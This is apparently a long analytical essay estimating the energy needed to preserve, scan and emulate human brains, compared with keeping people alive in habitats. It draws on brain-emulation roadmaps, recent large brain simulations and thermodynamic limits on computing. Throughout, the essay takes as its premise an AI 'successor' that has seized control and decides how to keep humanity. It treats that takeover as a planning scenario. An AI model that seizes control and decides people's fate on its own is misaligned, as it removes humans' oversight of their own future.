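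Some participants in online debates have raised the related objection that scanning takes so much energy that a young AI might have to keep people alive until it had more power. Others replied that the AI could use little energy to preserve everyone's tissue and scan it later. The figures support this reply. Preserving all eight billion brains takes half a day of the world's energy, and the successor could wait to scan them until it had a swarm.

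Waiting also changes where the scan belongs in the cost formula. A successor that scans at once pays for every brain as part of set-up. If it stores tissue, scanning becomes part of the revival cost, which it pays only for the people it brings back. With today's microscopes, and ignoring the small cost of preservation, the archive then takes less energy than living people once

time > chance of revival × 300,000 years

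If the chance of revival is one in a thousand, the break-even point is 300 years. If scanning were 3,000 times more efficient, the break-even point would be a century for certain revival and ten years for a one-in-ten chance. An archive that the successor never intended to open would break even within hours.

*Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive* argues for storing people before a method of revival exists, and compares this to the San Diego Frozen Zoo. When Kurt Benirschke began freezing animal cells there in the 1970s, nobody had cloned a mammal, and researchers are now starting to use his samples. But Benirschke already knew that frozen sperm could work after thawing and that DNA carried heredity. Nobody has yet recovered a memory from a preserved brain, so a successor storing people this way would be less sure that it had kept the right thing.

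### What a wiring map may omit

Electron microscope images show the shapes of neurons and where they touch, but very little about which signalling chemicals a synapse uses, which receptors receive them, or how many ion channels are in the membrane. These affect how strongly one neuron drives another. Gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between cells, are also hard to find in the images, and hormones and other slow chemical signals are mostly missing.

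A model built mostly from a brain's wiring can predict some behaviour. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the fruit fly's brain using its connectome and predictions of which chemical each neuron uses, and adjusted only one number to fit. The model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. But those behaviours are largely the same in every fly. The test did not cover what an individual fly had learned, which is the kind of information an archive of individuals is meant to keep.

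Expansion microscopy, which images swollen tissue, can identify particular molecules as well as shapes, but it produces more data. Using thirty colours would make the file thirty times larger, or about 560 exabytes per brain even after 128-fold compression. This is well above the range Zanichelli and colleagues give.

Preserved tissue may keep details that nobody has decided to look for. Nectome's founder believes that its method retains virtually all of the brain's proteins, fats and genetic material. But when MIT ended a research contract with the company in 2018, it said that neuroscientists did not know whether any method could preserve every kind of molecule involved in memory and the mind, according to Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome the 100 fatal brain freeze startup* (2018).

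Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many brains to fill gaps. A successor could learn some things once, such as how a synapse's shape relates to its strength, and apply them to everyone. It would still have to scan each person's wiring, and electron microscopy destroys the brain slice by slice. If the successor later found that it needed data on a molecule the scan did not record, it would have no tissue left to check.

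## Running emulations on today's computers

Running one person's brain scan in real time on today's computers would take roughly 20 megawatts, even with very simple models of neurons. That is about 2,000 times the power needed to keep a person alive in a sealed habitat with vertical farms, and about as much as the sunlight an untouched Earth receives per person.

### What the computer calculates

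At any moment each neuron in a brain has a voltage, each synapse has a strength, and so on. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a model that holds such numbers as its state and updates them again and again:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, I is the input from the senses, and f is the rule that turns one state into the next. In an emulation, f has to match the brain's own rule, though not exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with tiny differences diverge over time. They would accept a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

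The computing speed an emulation needs is

FLOP/s = number of parts × updates per second × operations per update

One of the simplest models of a spiking neuron is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which follows a single voltage V:

C × dV/dt = g × (E − V) + J

Charge leaks out through the membrane at a rate set by g, and this leak pulls V back towards its resting value E. The current J from the synapses pushes V up or down, and C sets how quickly V changes. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to every neuron it connects to, and V drops back to a fixed starting value. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulating this takes 4 to 40 operations for each millisecond of a neuron's activity. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also follows the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, takes a few hundred to well over a thousand.

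With the simple model, simulating a human brain's 86 billion neurons takes only 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Simulating the synapses takes far more because there are about 100 trillion of them and programs typically update each one every tenth of a millisecond. Even one operation per update would require 10^18 FLOP/s.

The time step and the precision of stored numbers also affect the cost. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that halving the time step typically doubles the computation. A program can store each number in 64 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and because there are so many synapses, saving a little memory on each one greatly reduces the hardware and power needed.

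### The levels in the 2008 roadmap

In the roadmap they wrote after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules of the brain down to quantum interactions between molecules, and estimated what emulating a human brain would require at most of them. The table shows eight of these levels. The power figures assume the efficiency of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that has led the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest machines since June 2026. It performs 52 billion operations per second per watt (TOP500, 2026).

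| What the model follows | FLOP/s | Power for one person | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 19 kW | the upkeep of two people in a sealed habitat |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 19 MW | the sunlight reaching Earth, per person |
| Ion channels and voltages along each neuron's branches | 10^22 | 190 GW | 1% of humanity's energy use |
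| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 190 TW | ten times humanity's energy use |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 1,900 TW | 100 times humanity's energy use |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 19,000 TW | a ninth of all the sunlight reaching Earth |
| Where those complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 1.9 × 10^19 W | 110 times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 1.9 × 10^32 W | 500,000 Suns |

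Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which leaves out the single-molecule row. They don't expect anyone to emulate a brain molecule by molecule. Even powerful computers can usually simulate only a few millionths of a second of atomic motion in an ion channel, so molecular models are more likely to supply measurements for simpler models.

Most people at the 2007 workshop thought the right level of detail lay somewhere between individual spikes and concentrations of small molecules. The power needed grows ten-million-fold between those two rows. Later advances in neuroscience have not settled the question, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain".

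### Matching a brain's abilities is a different target

A much lower figure often appears in discussions of AI. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary at under 10%.

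Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. If modelling the effects of each spike at a synapse takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He checks this estimate against artificial systems that do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, and against physical limits on how much computation the brain's energy supply could support. He also briefly considers how fast signals can travel within the brain.

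A leading AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second and draws around a kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. If Carlsmith is right, one chip might be fast enough to match what a person can do, while using a tenth of the power needed to keep that person alive in a sealed habitat.

But such a machine would not be any particular person. Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to match the brain's task performance, which a program could do without sharing any human's memories. He also notes that the most efficient way of doing a task need not resemble the brain's way, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the workings of one particular brain. His estimate therefore applies to replacing people's labour and is little guide to the computing power needed to run particular people as emulations.

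### Two reference designs from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two kinds of emulation. The simple design uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and each arriving spike produces a current that rises and fades. The more detailed design divides every neuron into five compartments, each following the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, so a signal can start in one branch and spread to the rest of the cell. Its synapses also weaken with repeated use and then recover, or briefly grow stronger.

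The table shows calculations for both designs with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The assumed requirements are ten operations per synapse update and three stored numbers per synapse in the simple design, and twenty operations and six stored numbers in the detailed one.

| | Simple | Five compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron per millisecond | 4–40 | about 1,500–6,000 |
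| All neurons | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1–5 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
| All synapses, updated every 0.1 ms | 10^19 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Memory at 4 bytes per number | 1.2 petabytes | 2.4 petabytes |

Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, gives similar totals of about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes for the simplest human-scale model, and says it would need 20,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. But his figure for a single neuron, 1 to 10 million operations a second, implies only about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse brain also scales up to about 10^17 for a human brain. Estimates for the simplest model therefore differ by a factor of a hundred, probably in large part because they include different amounts of computation for the synapses.

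Most of that work is unnecessary in principle. The program updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, but a synapse needs little calculation until a spike arrives, which happened 7 to 30 times a second on average in the runs described below. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At 7 spikes a second, the synapses in the simple design would need 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what updating them at every step requires. The detailed design would save less, because its neurons change continuously and the program has to keep updating them. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that tracking a vast number of events also takes computation, and that software for GPUs mostly lacks the necessary tools.

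Both designs leave out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole regions respond), and the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning. Such an emulation might have all of a person's past memories, but Zanichelli and colleagues state that it could not form new ones.

Neither design would count as an emulation by Schons's own list of requirements, which includes changes in wiring caused by activity, some non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems such as hormones. The totals above are therefore the cost of something less than the emulation most people would want for themselves.

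They also exclude the work of fitting the model to the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found too little data to estimate that cost. Doing this work less carefully could have serious consequences. Linssen and Koene point out that synapses missing from a reconstruction might erase or distort memories. Linssen and Koene propose testing an emulated person on a wide range of skills and then choosing the cheapest design that performs well enough. A successor would have to decide what counts as well enough, and the emulated people might disagree.

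### The Fudan run

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a model with 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as many neurons as a human brain has. They ran the model, which had 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 GPUs. It had nearly 600 synapses per neuron, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

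The model ran far slower than a brain, and its speed depended on how often the neurons fired:

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Computing time for one second of brain activity |
|---|---|
| 7 | 65 seconds |
| 15 | 79 seconds |
| 30 | 119 seconds |

Schons's figure of 1/120 of real time matches only the busiest case. Even so, this was a large advance over an IBM network of 65 billion neurons, which had a third as many synapses and had needed 388 seconds to simulate each second of activity.

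The team guessed most of the wiring. They scanned one member's brain with MRI, in cubes 3 millimetres across, and used the scan to estimate how likely each cube was to connect to each of the others. Each cube of cortex contained about 830,000 model neurons. The scan could not show which neurons were connected, so the program connected them at random, following known statistics.

The model's output had a correlation of 0.93 with the recorded signals when its settings were tuned to the scanned person's brain activity at rest. During a task in which the person rated pictures, the average correlation was 0.52. These signals measure blood flow in each cube, so the match shows that the model had roughly the right activity in roughly the right places. The model could not contain any of the person's memories, because those depend on details far too small for the scan to detect.

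The program also took coarse time steps of one millisecond. After one second, its voltages differed by about 5% from those of a run with much finer steps. Lu and colleagues found this difference acceptable for comparison with MRI data, but it tends to grow over longer runs.

### Chips that wait for data

In theory, the Fudan machine was fast enough to do much better. *Digital Twin Brain*, an earlier account of the system by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), gives each GPU a peak speed of 9 trillion operations a second. The fastest part of the calculation they measured reached 0.15 trillion, less than 2% of the peak. The rest of the capacity sat idle while the chips fetched numbers from memory or waited for spikes from other chips.

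A computer emulating a brain has to move each synapse's strength from memory to the processor, use it for a few operations and put it back, whereas a brain stores that strength at the synapse and uses it there. AI programs suit such hardware better because they work on large, regular blocks of numbers and can reuse each number many times. An emulation can reuse little because spikes travel to thousands of scattered targets.

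The gap between how fast chips can process data and how fast they can move it has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that compounds to nearly 60,000-fold for processing, about 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for the links.

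### Larger runs in 2025 and 2026

The largest run so far, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), modelled 86 billion neurons and a realistic 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the LineShine supercomputer's 22,680 nodes. It sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak, which is typical for work that depends on memory. On a standard test of such work, LineShine reaches 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 0.8% of its peak, according to TOP500.

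Feng and colleagues found that each of the program's processes sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of only 357 bytes. The network works best with packets of several thousand bytes, and messages this small would use only about 4% of a link's capacity if sent one at a time. The team therefore bundled spikes that were heading the same way. They also used the natural delay before a spike reaches its target to send it while the machine did other calculations.

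CerebroSim's way of saving memory would not work for emulating a real person. Instead of storing synapses, it recreates a neuron's connections whenever the neuron fires, using a random-number formula that gives the same result each time. (Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who built an early brain-scale model, did something similar because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the model's synapses.) This method works only because the simulated connections were random to begin with. A person's synapses record what that person has learned, and no short formula can regenerate them.

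In the team's tests, a version of CerebroSim that stored the synapses used three times as much memory as one that recreated them. The whole-brain version needs at least 4,608 nodes, which have about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, so emulating a particular person with stored synapses might take about 8 petabytes on this system. LineShine, the fastest supercomputer in the ranking, has about 13 petabytes, enough for one such emulation.

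A European team stores every synapse, which is harder. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, tested their software on up to 1,024 GPUs and calculated that JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. According to Futurism, team member Markus Diesmann expects a model of that size to behave in qualitatively different ways from smaller ones. The team has also run a realistic model of the vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. It ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs.

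More detailed models need far more power. In 2025, according to the Allen Institute, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron had many compartments and realistic ion channels. The run took more than nine-tenths of Fugaku, which draws about 30 megawatts, so it used about 3 watts per neuron, compared with less than a thousandth of a watt for CerebroSim. At 3 watts per neuron, emulating a human brain would need 260 gigawatts, even if it ran no faster than the mouse model. This is close to the 190 gigawatts that the roadmap's figure implies for the same level of detail.

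In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Fudan work, Wang and Aimone (2024) ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will be the bigger challenge. Simulations run since then suggest that complexity is. Computers can now simulate as many neurons and synapses as the brain has, but only with neurons that don't learn and wiring that isn't copied from any particular person's brain.

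### Power per person

The most direct estimate starts from Schons's 20,000 GPUs. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1 kilowatt per GPU is a reasonable round figure, and 20,000 GPUs need 20 megawatts. That is 200,000 times the power a living body uses. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the emulation would run in real time. Schons expects it to run slower, because the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data.

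We can check this against actual runs. If each of the Fudan team's GPUs drew 300 watts, the whole set drew 4.2 megawatts. The model took 65 seconds to produce one second of brain activity, so each second of activity used 270 million joules. Running in real time would have required 270 megawatts, or 500 megawatts at the highest firing rate. The macaque model gives a similar result. At 300 watts each, its 32 GPUs drew about 10 kilowatts, and scaling that up to 100 trillion synapses running in real time gives 600 megawatts.

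CerebroSim's share of LineShine's power was about 34 megawatts. A real-time emulation would need that much power only if the model ran as fast as a brain. If it ran at a tenth of that speed, the equivalent figure would be 340 megawatts.

Computers built to imitate neurons do better. Intel's Hala Point keeps memory and processing together and works mainly when spikes arrive. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. About 780 of them could hold 100 trillion synapses and would draw about 2 megawatts. Nobody has linked that many, and the links would use additional power and might slow the system down.

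The table compares these estimates with 10.5 kilowatts, the upkeep of a living person fed from today's less efficient vertical farms.

| Basis of the estimate | Power for one emulation in real time | Compared with a living person |
|---|---|---|
| Hala Point, scaled up by synapses | 2 MW | 190 times |
| 20,000 GPUs at 1 kW each | 20 MW | 1,900 times |
| CerebroSim, if it kept pace with a brain | 34 MW | 3,300 times |
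| Fudan run, 7 spikes a second | 270 MW | 26,000 times |
| Fudan run, 30 spikes a second | 500 MW | 48,000 times |
| Macaque model, scaled up by synapses | 600 MW | 57,000 times |

Older hardware explains part of the spread. The Fudan team's GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 80 for an H100, so the model was split among more chips and more spikes had to travel between them. Twenty megawatts is a reasonable middle estimate for simple neurons on good current hardware, though the actual figure could be perhaps ten times higher or lower.

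At 20 megawatts each, eight billion emulations would need 1.6 × 10^17 watts, which is 8,000 times humanity's present energy use and nearly equal to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Computers on the ground that ran on anything but local sunlight would give off more than enough heat to start the planet losing its water to space, so the successor would have to put them elsewhere.

An AI that had just taken control could emulate very few people. All the energy humanity now uses would power a million emulations, or one for every 8,000 people alive. The 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies need would power 40,000.

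An eight-GPU server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 20,000 GPUs weigh about 325 tonnes, a third of the Stanford torus's mass per resident.

### Running slowly, or not at all

A successor could reduce the power an emulation draws by running it slowly, but each year of the emulated person's experience would still take the same amount of energy. At a tenth of real-time speed, an emulation might draw 2 megawatts instead of 20, but a year of experience would take ten years. The reduction in power might be smaller than this, because the machine would still have to hold petabytes of data, and with fewer chips it would have to keep moving parts of the emulated brain in and out of slower storage.

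Stopping an emulation would save nearly everything needed to run it. The successor could store the emulation's 1 to 3 petabytes of state in 13 to 39 kilograms of glass plates and switch off the computers. The person would then be in a dormant archive, but reviving them would be unusually easy because it would only require loading the data back, without a new scan or a twenty-year upbringing.

A successor that scanned brains with today's microscopes would use about 10^17 joules per brain. An emulation running at 20 megawatts would take about 160 years to use that much energy.

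### A body and somewhere to live

An emulated brain needs input and something to control. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much of a body that requires. One view is that a faithful emulation would have to copy the original body closely, because people's skills are tuned to the length and strength of their own limbs, and their hormones shape their moods and drives. The other is that people remain themselves after losing limbs or having organs replaced, so any body that gives the brain workable feedback would be enough, provided the brain can adapt. That condition matters here because neither of the 2025 designs can learn lasting new skills.

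A workable virtual body should cost much less to run than the brain. Existing physics programs can already model muscles and skeletons on ordinary computers. The senses take in limited data, since each optic nerve has only about a million fibres and carries roughly as much information as a high-definition video. If the successor set aside ten GPUs per person for a body, its surroundings and their translation into nerve signals, which is a guess, this would add only 10 kilowatts, or 0.05% of the power the brain needs. People who lived in the same virtual town could share one simulation of its streets and weather, though they would all have to run at the same speed to hold a conversation.

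If the body had to be accurate down to its chemistry, modelling it could cost more than modelling the brain with simple neurons, because about 98% of a person's weight is outside the brain. A successor could avoid most of this cost by measuring how hormones usually rise and fall and feeding those patterns to the emulation.

The successor might prefer to give some people a robot body in the real world. A humanoid robot draws a few hundred watts, which is also negligible compared with 20 megawatts.

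### Living people are cheaper for now

Running a person as an emulation on today's computers takes far more power than keeping that person alive. An emulation needs 1,900 times as much power as keeping a person in a sealed habitat with vertical farms. It needs 20,000 times as much as a habitat with efficient microbial food, which might use only 1 kilowatt per person. Even in the most favourable estimate, based on Hala Point, an emulation needs 190 times as much power as the habitat with vertical farms.

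Intel says that Hala Point can run its neurons up to 20 times faster than a brain. If 780 linked machines could maintain that speed, a second of experience would take about 100,000 joules, which is still about ten times what a living person in the habitat uses in a second. The emulation would also lack long-term memory, and the successor would first have to scan the brain.

Leaving the Earth untouched is the only option that might use more sunlight than emulations. It takes 21 megawatts of sunlight per person. An emulation on GPUs would use 20 megawatts of electricity, which would take about 60 megawatts of sunlight if the collectors turned a third of it into power. This is about three times what an untouched Earth takes, and it would not preserve any wildlife. An emulation on something like Hala Point would use about 6 megawatts of sunlight, less than a third as much as an untouched Earth.

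With today's hardware, keeping people as uploads would cost more than keeping them physically alive, though Greenblatt expects it to cost less. To match the vertical farms, computers would have to run the same simple emulation on about 1/2,000 of the power that GPUs need now. If their efficiency doubled every two years, that would take about 22 years. It would take longer if a faithful emulation needed more detail. By the roadmap's figures, tracking ion channels along every branch would add another factor of 10,000.

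## Running emulations near the physical limits of computing

Physics allows computers tens of thousands of times more efficient than today's GPUs. On such a machine, an emulation with simple neurons might draw about 300 watts, three times what a human body uses but well below the 1,000 to 10,500 watts it takes to keep someone alive in a sealed habitat. An emulation that simulated every neuron's ion channels would still use more power than the habitat, unless the successor could build computers that hardly ever erase information.

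### The heat from erasing a bit

An unknown bit can be a 0 or a 1, and once a computer has reset it to 0, only one possibility is left. This lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit loses. At temperature T, that means giving them at least this much heat:

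E = kT ln 2

This minimum is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At 300 kelvins (27°C), it is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 J

Carlsmith uses the limit to estimate how much computing a brain could do. A brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvins, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If its basic steps were like operations on 8-bit numbers and erased only 8 bits each, it could do about 10^21 of them a second. A brain could in principle do useful computing while erasing very little, so Carlsmith does not treat this as a strict ceiling. He still thinks it very unlikely that matching a brain's abilities takes more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, mainly because neurons seem to waste a lot of energy, with a single spike giving off 10 to 100 billion times kT.

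An emulation, which also has to imitate the brain's mechanisms, might need more computation. Carlsmith describes an attempt to simulate an old microprocessor transistor by transistor, which took about a million clock cycles on a modern computer for each cycle of the original. Emulating a brain in more detail than necessary could be just as wasteful.

### Power at each level of detail

A computer's minimum power depends on how many bits it erases per operation. When an AND gate outputs 0, it erases the information about which of three possible input pairs it received. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard as much as one bit per gate every clock cycle. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers to get a 32-bit result erases at least 32 bits if the machine keeps neither input, and real circuits erase many more. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient current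 designs erase 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, which is 128 bits for 4-bit numbers and about 8,200 for 32-bit ones.

The table assumes that each operation erases 10,000 bits, a round figure for 32-bit arithmetic, and that the computer runs at 300 kelvins and gives off only the Landauer limit of heat for each bit erased. One operation then takes 2.9 × 10^-17 joules.

| FLOP/s | What the model follows | Power for one person | Power for eight billion |
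|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 0.03 W | 230 MW |
| 10^18 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 29 W | 230 GW |
| 10^19 | The simple 2025 design, updating every synapse at every step | 290 W | 2.3 TW |
| 10^22 | Ion channels along each neuron's branches | 290 kW | 2,300 TW |
| 10^25 | Concentrations of small molecules | 290 MW | 2.3 × 10^18 W |
| 10^30 | Where protein complexes are in the cell | 29 TW | 2.3 × 10^23 W |

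If each emulation needed 10^19 FLOP/s, emulating everyone would take about 12% of humanity's present energy use. If each needed 10^25 FLOP/s, it would take 13 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is still only one part in 170 million of the Sun's output.

### Where emulations and bodies break even

If a living person needs P watts and a computer erases b bits per operation, the two use equal power when the emulation runs at

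FLOP/s = P / (b × kT ln 2)

With 100 watts for a body, 10,000 bits and 300 kelvins, the break-even point is about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It changes in proportion to the assumptions:

| Bits erased per operation | At 300 K | At 30 K | At 3 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^18 |

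The bottom row also describes a computer that erases 10,000 bits per operation and gives off 100 times the Landauer limit for each bit, which may be closer to what ordinary circuits can achieve. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip it too often.

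Refrigerating the computer would not reduce the minimum energy the emulation needs. A computer running at a low temperature in surroundings at 300 kelvins gives off less heat per bit, but even an ideal refrigerator needs extra energy to pump that heat out, which brings the total back to the Landauer limit at 300 kelvins. To save energy, the computer has to shed its heat into something already cold, such as deep space. However, radiators emit much less heat per square metre at low temperatures. At 300 kelvins, the 10^18 FLOP/s emulation needs about 0.06 square metres of radiating surface. At 30 kelvins it uses a tenth of the power but needs about 63 square metres.

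The 100-watt comparison is biased against emulations, because a successor that houses people must also grow their food. A habitat with efficient microbial food needs 1 kilowatt per person, which would run an emulation at 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, assuming 300 kelvins and 10,000 bits per FLOP. A habitat with today's less efficient vertical farms needs 10.5 kilowatts, which raises the break-even point to 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Each person's share of the sunlight reaching an untouched Earth could generate about 7 megawatts of electricity, enough to run an emulation at 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s.

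The simple 2025 design would take more power than a body but less than either habitat. A model with ion channels would take more than the habitats but much less than an untouched Earth, and one that tracked small molecules would take more than any of them. To run the ion-channel model on 10.5 kilowatts, the successor would have to erase fewer than about 370 bits per operation or run the computer at 11 kelvins. Running it on 100 watts would require erasing only three or four bits per operation or cooling the computer to a tenth of a kelvin, which is colder than space is now.

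### How far ordinary chips can go

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient chips could become while still using CMOS, the basic technology of today's chips. They consider the energy to switch each transistor, the number of transistors that switch per operation, and the energy to charge the wires between them. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, or about 2.9 × 10^14 on 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is roughly 200 times better than an H100, and the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

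A 200-fold improvement would cut the power an emulation needs from today's 20 megawatts to about 100 kilowatts, still more than nine times what a living person needs in a habitat with vertical farms. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, according to Ho and colleagues. At that rate, GPUs would reach the 200-fold limit about 21 years after the H100.

The remaining gap might be wider, because the estimate for wires mainly covers the short ones inside the arithmetic units. Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 trillionths of a joule, more than 30 times as much as a whole 16-bit operation. Emulations spend most of their time fetching data, so a successor would gain more from putting memory next to the processors than from better arithmetic. If it also updated synapses only when spikes arrived, the simple design's synapses would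 take 24 watts at the estimated ceiling, not counting the energy to move the data.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer argued in 1961 that most real computation has to erase information, but in 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to convert any computation into one that does not (*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, 2026). The resulting program is reversible, meaning each state of the machine determines both the state before it and the state after it. A computer that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 cannot recover the original numbers, but if it also keeps the 3, it can subtract to get the 5.

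Keeping every intermediate result would soon fill the memory. In Bennett's method, the computer runs forward and saves its intermediate results, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs backward until only the input and the answer remain. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker who retraces their steps and removes every trace of the journey.

The method takes time and memory. Thumann and Soloveichik's *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) treats a computation as a line of saved states, or checkpoints, each of which follows from the last. This describes an emulation well. If the computer has room for S checkpoints and never erases one, it can go at most 2^(S−1) steps and still clear the intermediate checkpoints by running steps in reverse. Each extra checkpoint doubles that limit but nearly triples the work.

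Reversible steps also give off some heat because of friction. In Thumann and Soloveichik's model, the heat per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so it reaches zero only if the machine runs infinitely slowly. Avoiding erasure takes extra steps, so it can waste energy. They prove that the best schedule for a long computation is to go forward reversibly for a fixed number of steps, erase one old checkpoint and repeat. In one of their examples, the computer has room for four checkpoints, and erasing one takes as much energy as eight reversible moves. The computer should then advance four steps using nine reversible moves and erase one checkpoint, which takes the energy of 17 moves, or 4.25 per step. Erasing an old checkpoint after every step would take the energy of 9 moves per step. If erasing takes less energy than a reversible move, the computer should erase each old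 checkpoint immediately, and more memory won't help.

This could greatly lower the minimum power an emulation needs. The simple 2025 design updates its 1.2-petabyte state 10,000 times a second. If all the arithmetic were reversible and the computer erased one complete old state per update, the Landauer limit at 300 kelvins would be about 0.28 watts, compared with 290 watts in the table. With room for 12 checkpoints, or about 14 petabytes, it would have to erase a state only once every 1,024 updates, which would cut the minimum to about 0.3 milliwatts. However, Bennett's original way of cleaning up would then take nearly 58 moves per update. To keep the emulation running in real time, the machine would have to move faster, which produces more friction, or use more hardware. Thumann and Soloveichik also leave out the energy needed to store data, move it around and drive the clock.

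If the successor could keep friction low, its main constraint would be matter. *On Eating the Sun* argues that an advanced AI would need far more energy as material for its computers than as power to run them, because the number of calculations a machine can perform each second is limited by its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that puts the limit for a one-kilogram computer at about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. But Lloyd's computer would hold its data in matter as hot as a thermonuclear explosion, so it is a poor guide to what anyone could build.

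### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Reversible chips can save energy long before they approach the Landauer limit. Switching a transistor in an ordinary chip takes about a million times as much energy as that limit, according to *RENESIS* (2026), because the chip changes its voltages abruptly and wastes the stored electrical energy each time. An "adiabatic" chip raises and lowers its voltages gradually, so the power supply can recover much of the energy.

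In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested Ice River, a chip that puts reversible logic and a power supply of this kind on the same piece of silicon. It used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. A GPU emulation would have to use 99.95% less energy to match a living person in a habitat with vertical farms. Vaire's cofounder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the first chip's logic simple and that the second would aim for competitive performance, power and area.

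Size and speed are the main obstacles. The circuit that recycles energy in Vaire's design is about 0.034 millimetres across, which *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large AI processor, describes as far too big for its densely packed chips. Adiabatic chips are also slow. Because they run cool, engineers can pack them closely to make up some of the speed, but this requires buying more chips. *RENESIS* describes software that automatically converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, and suggests that reversible circuits suit repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy. An emulation that updates the same synapses thousands of times a second does this kind of work.

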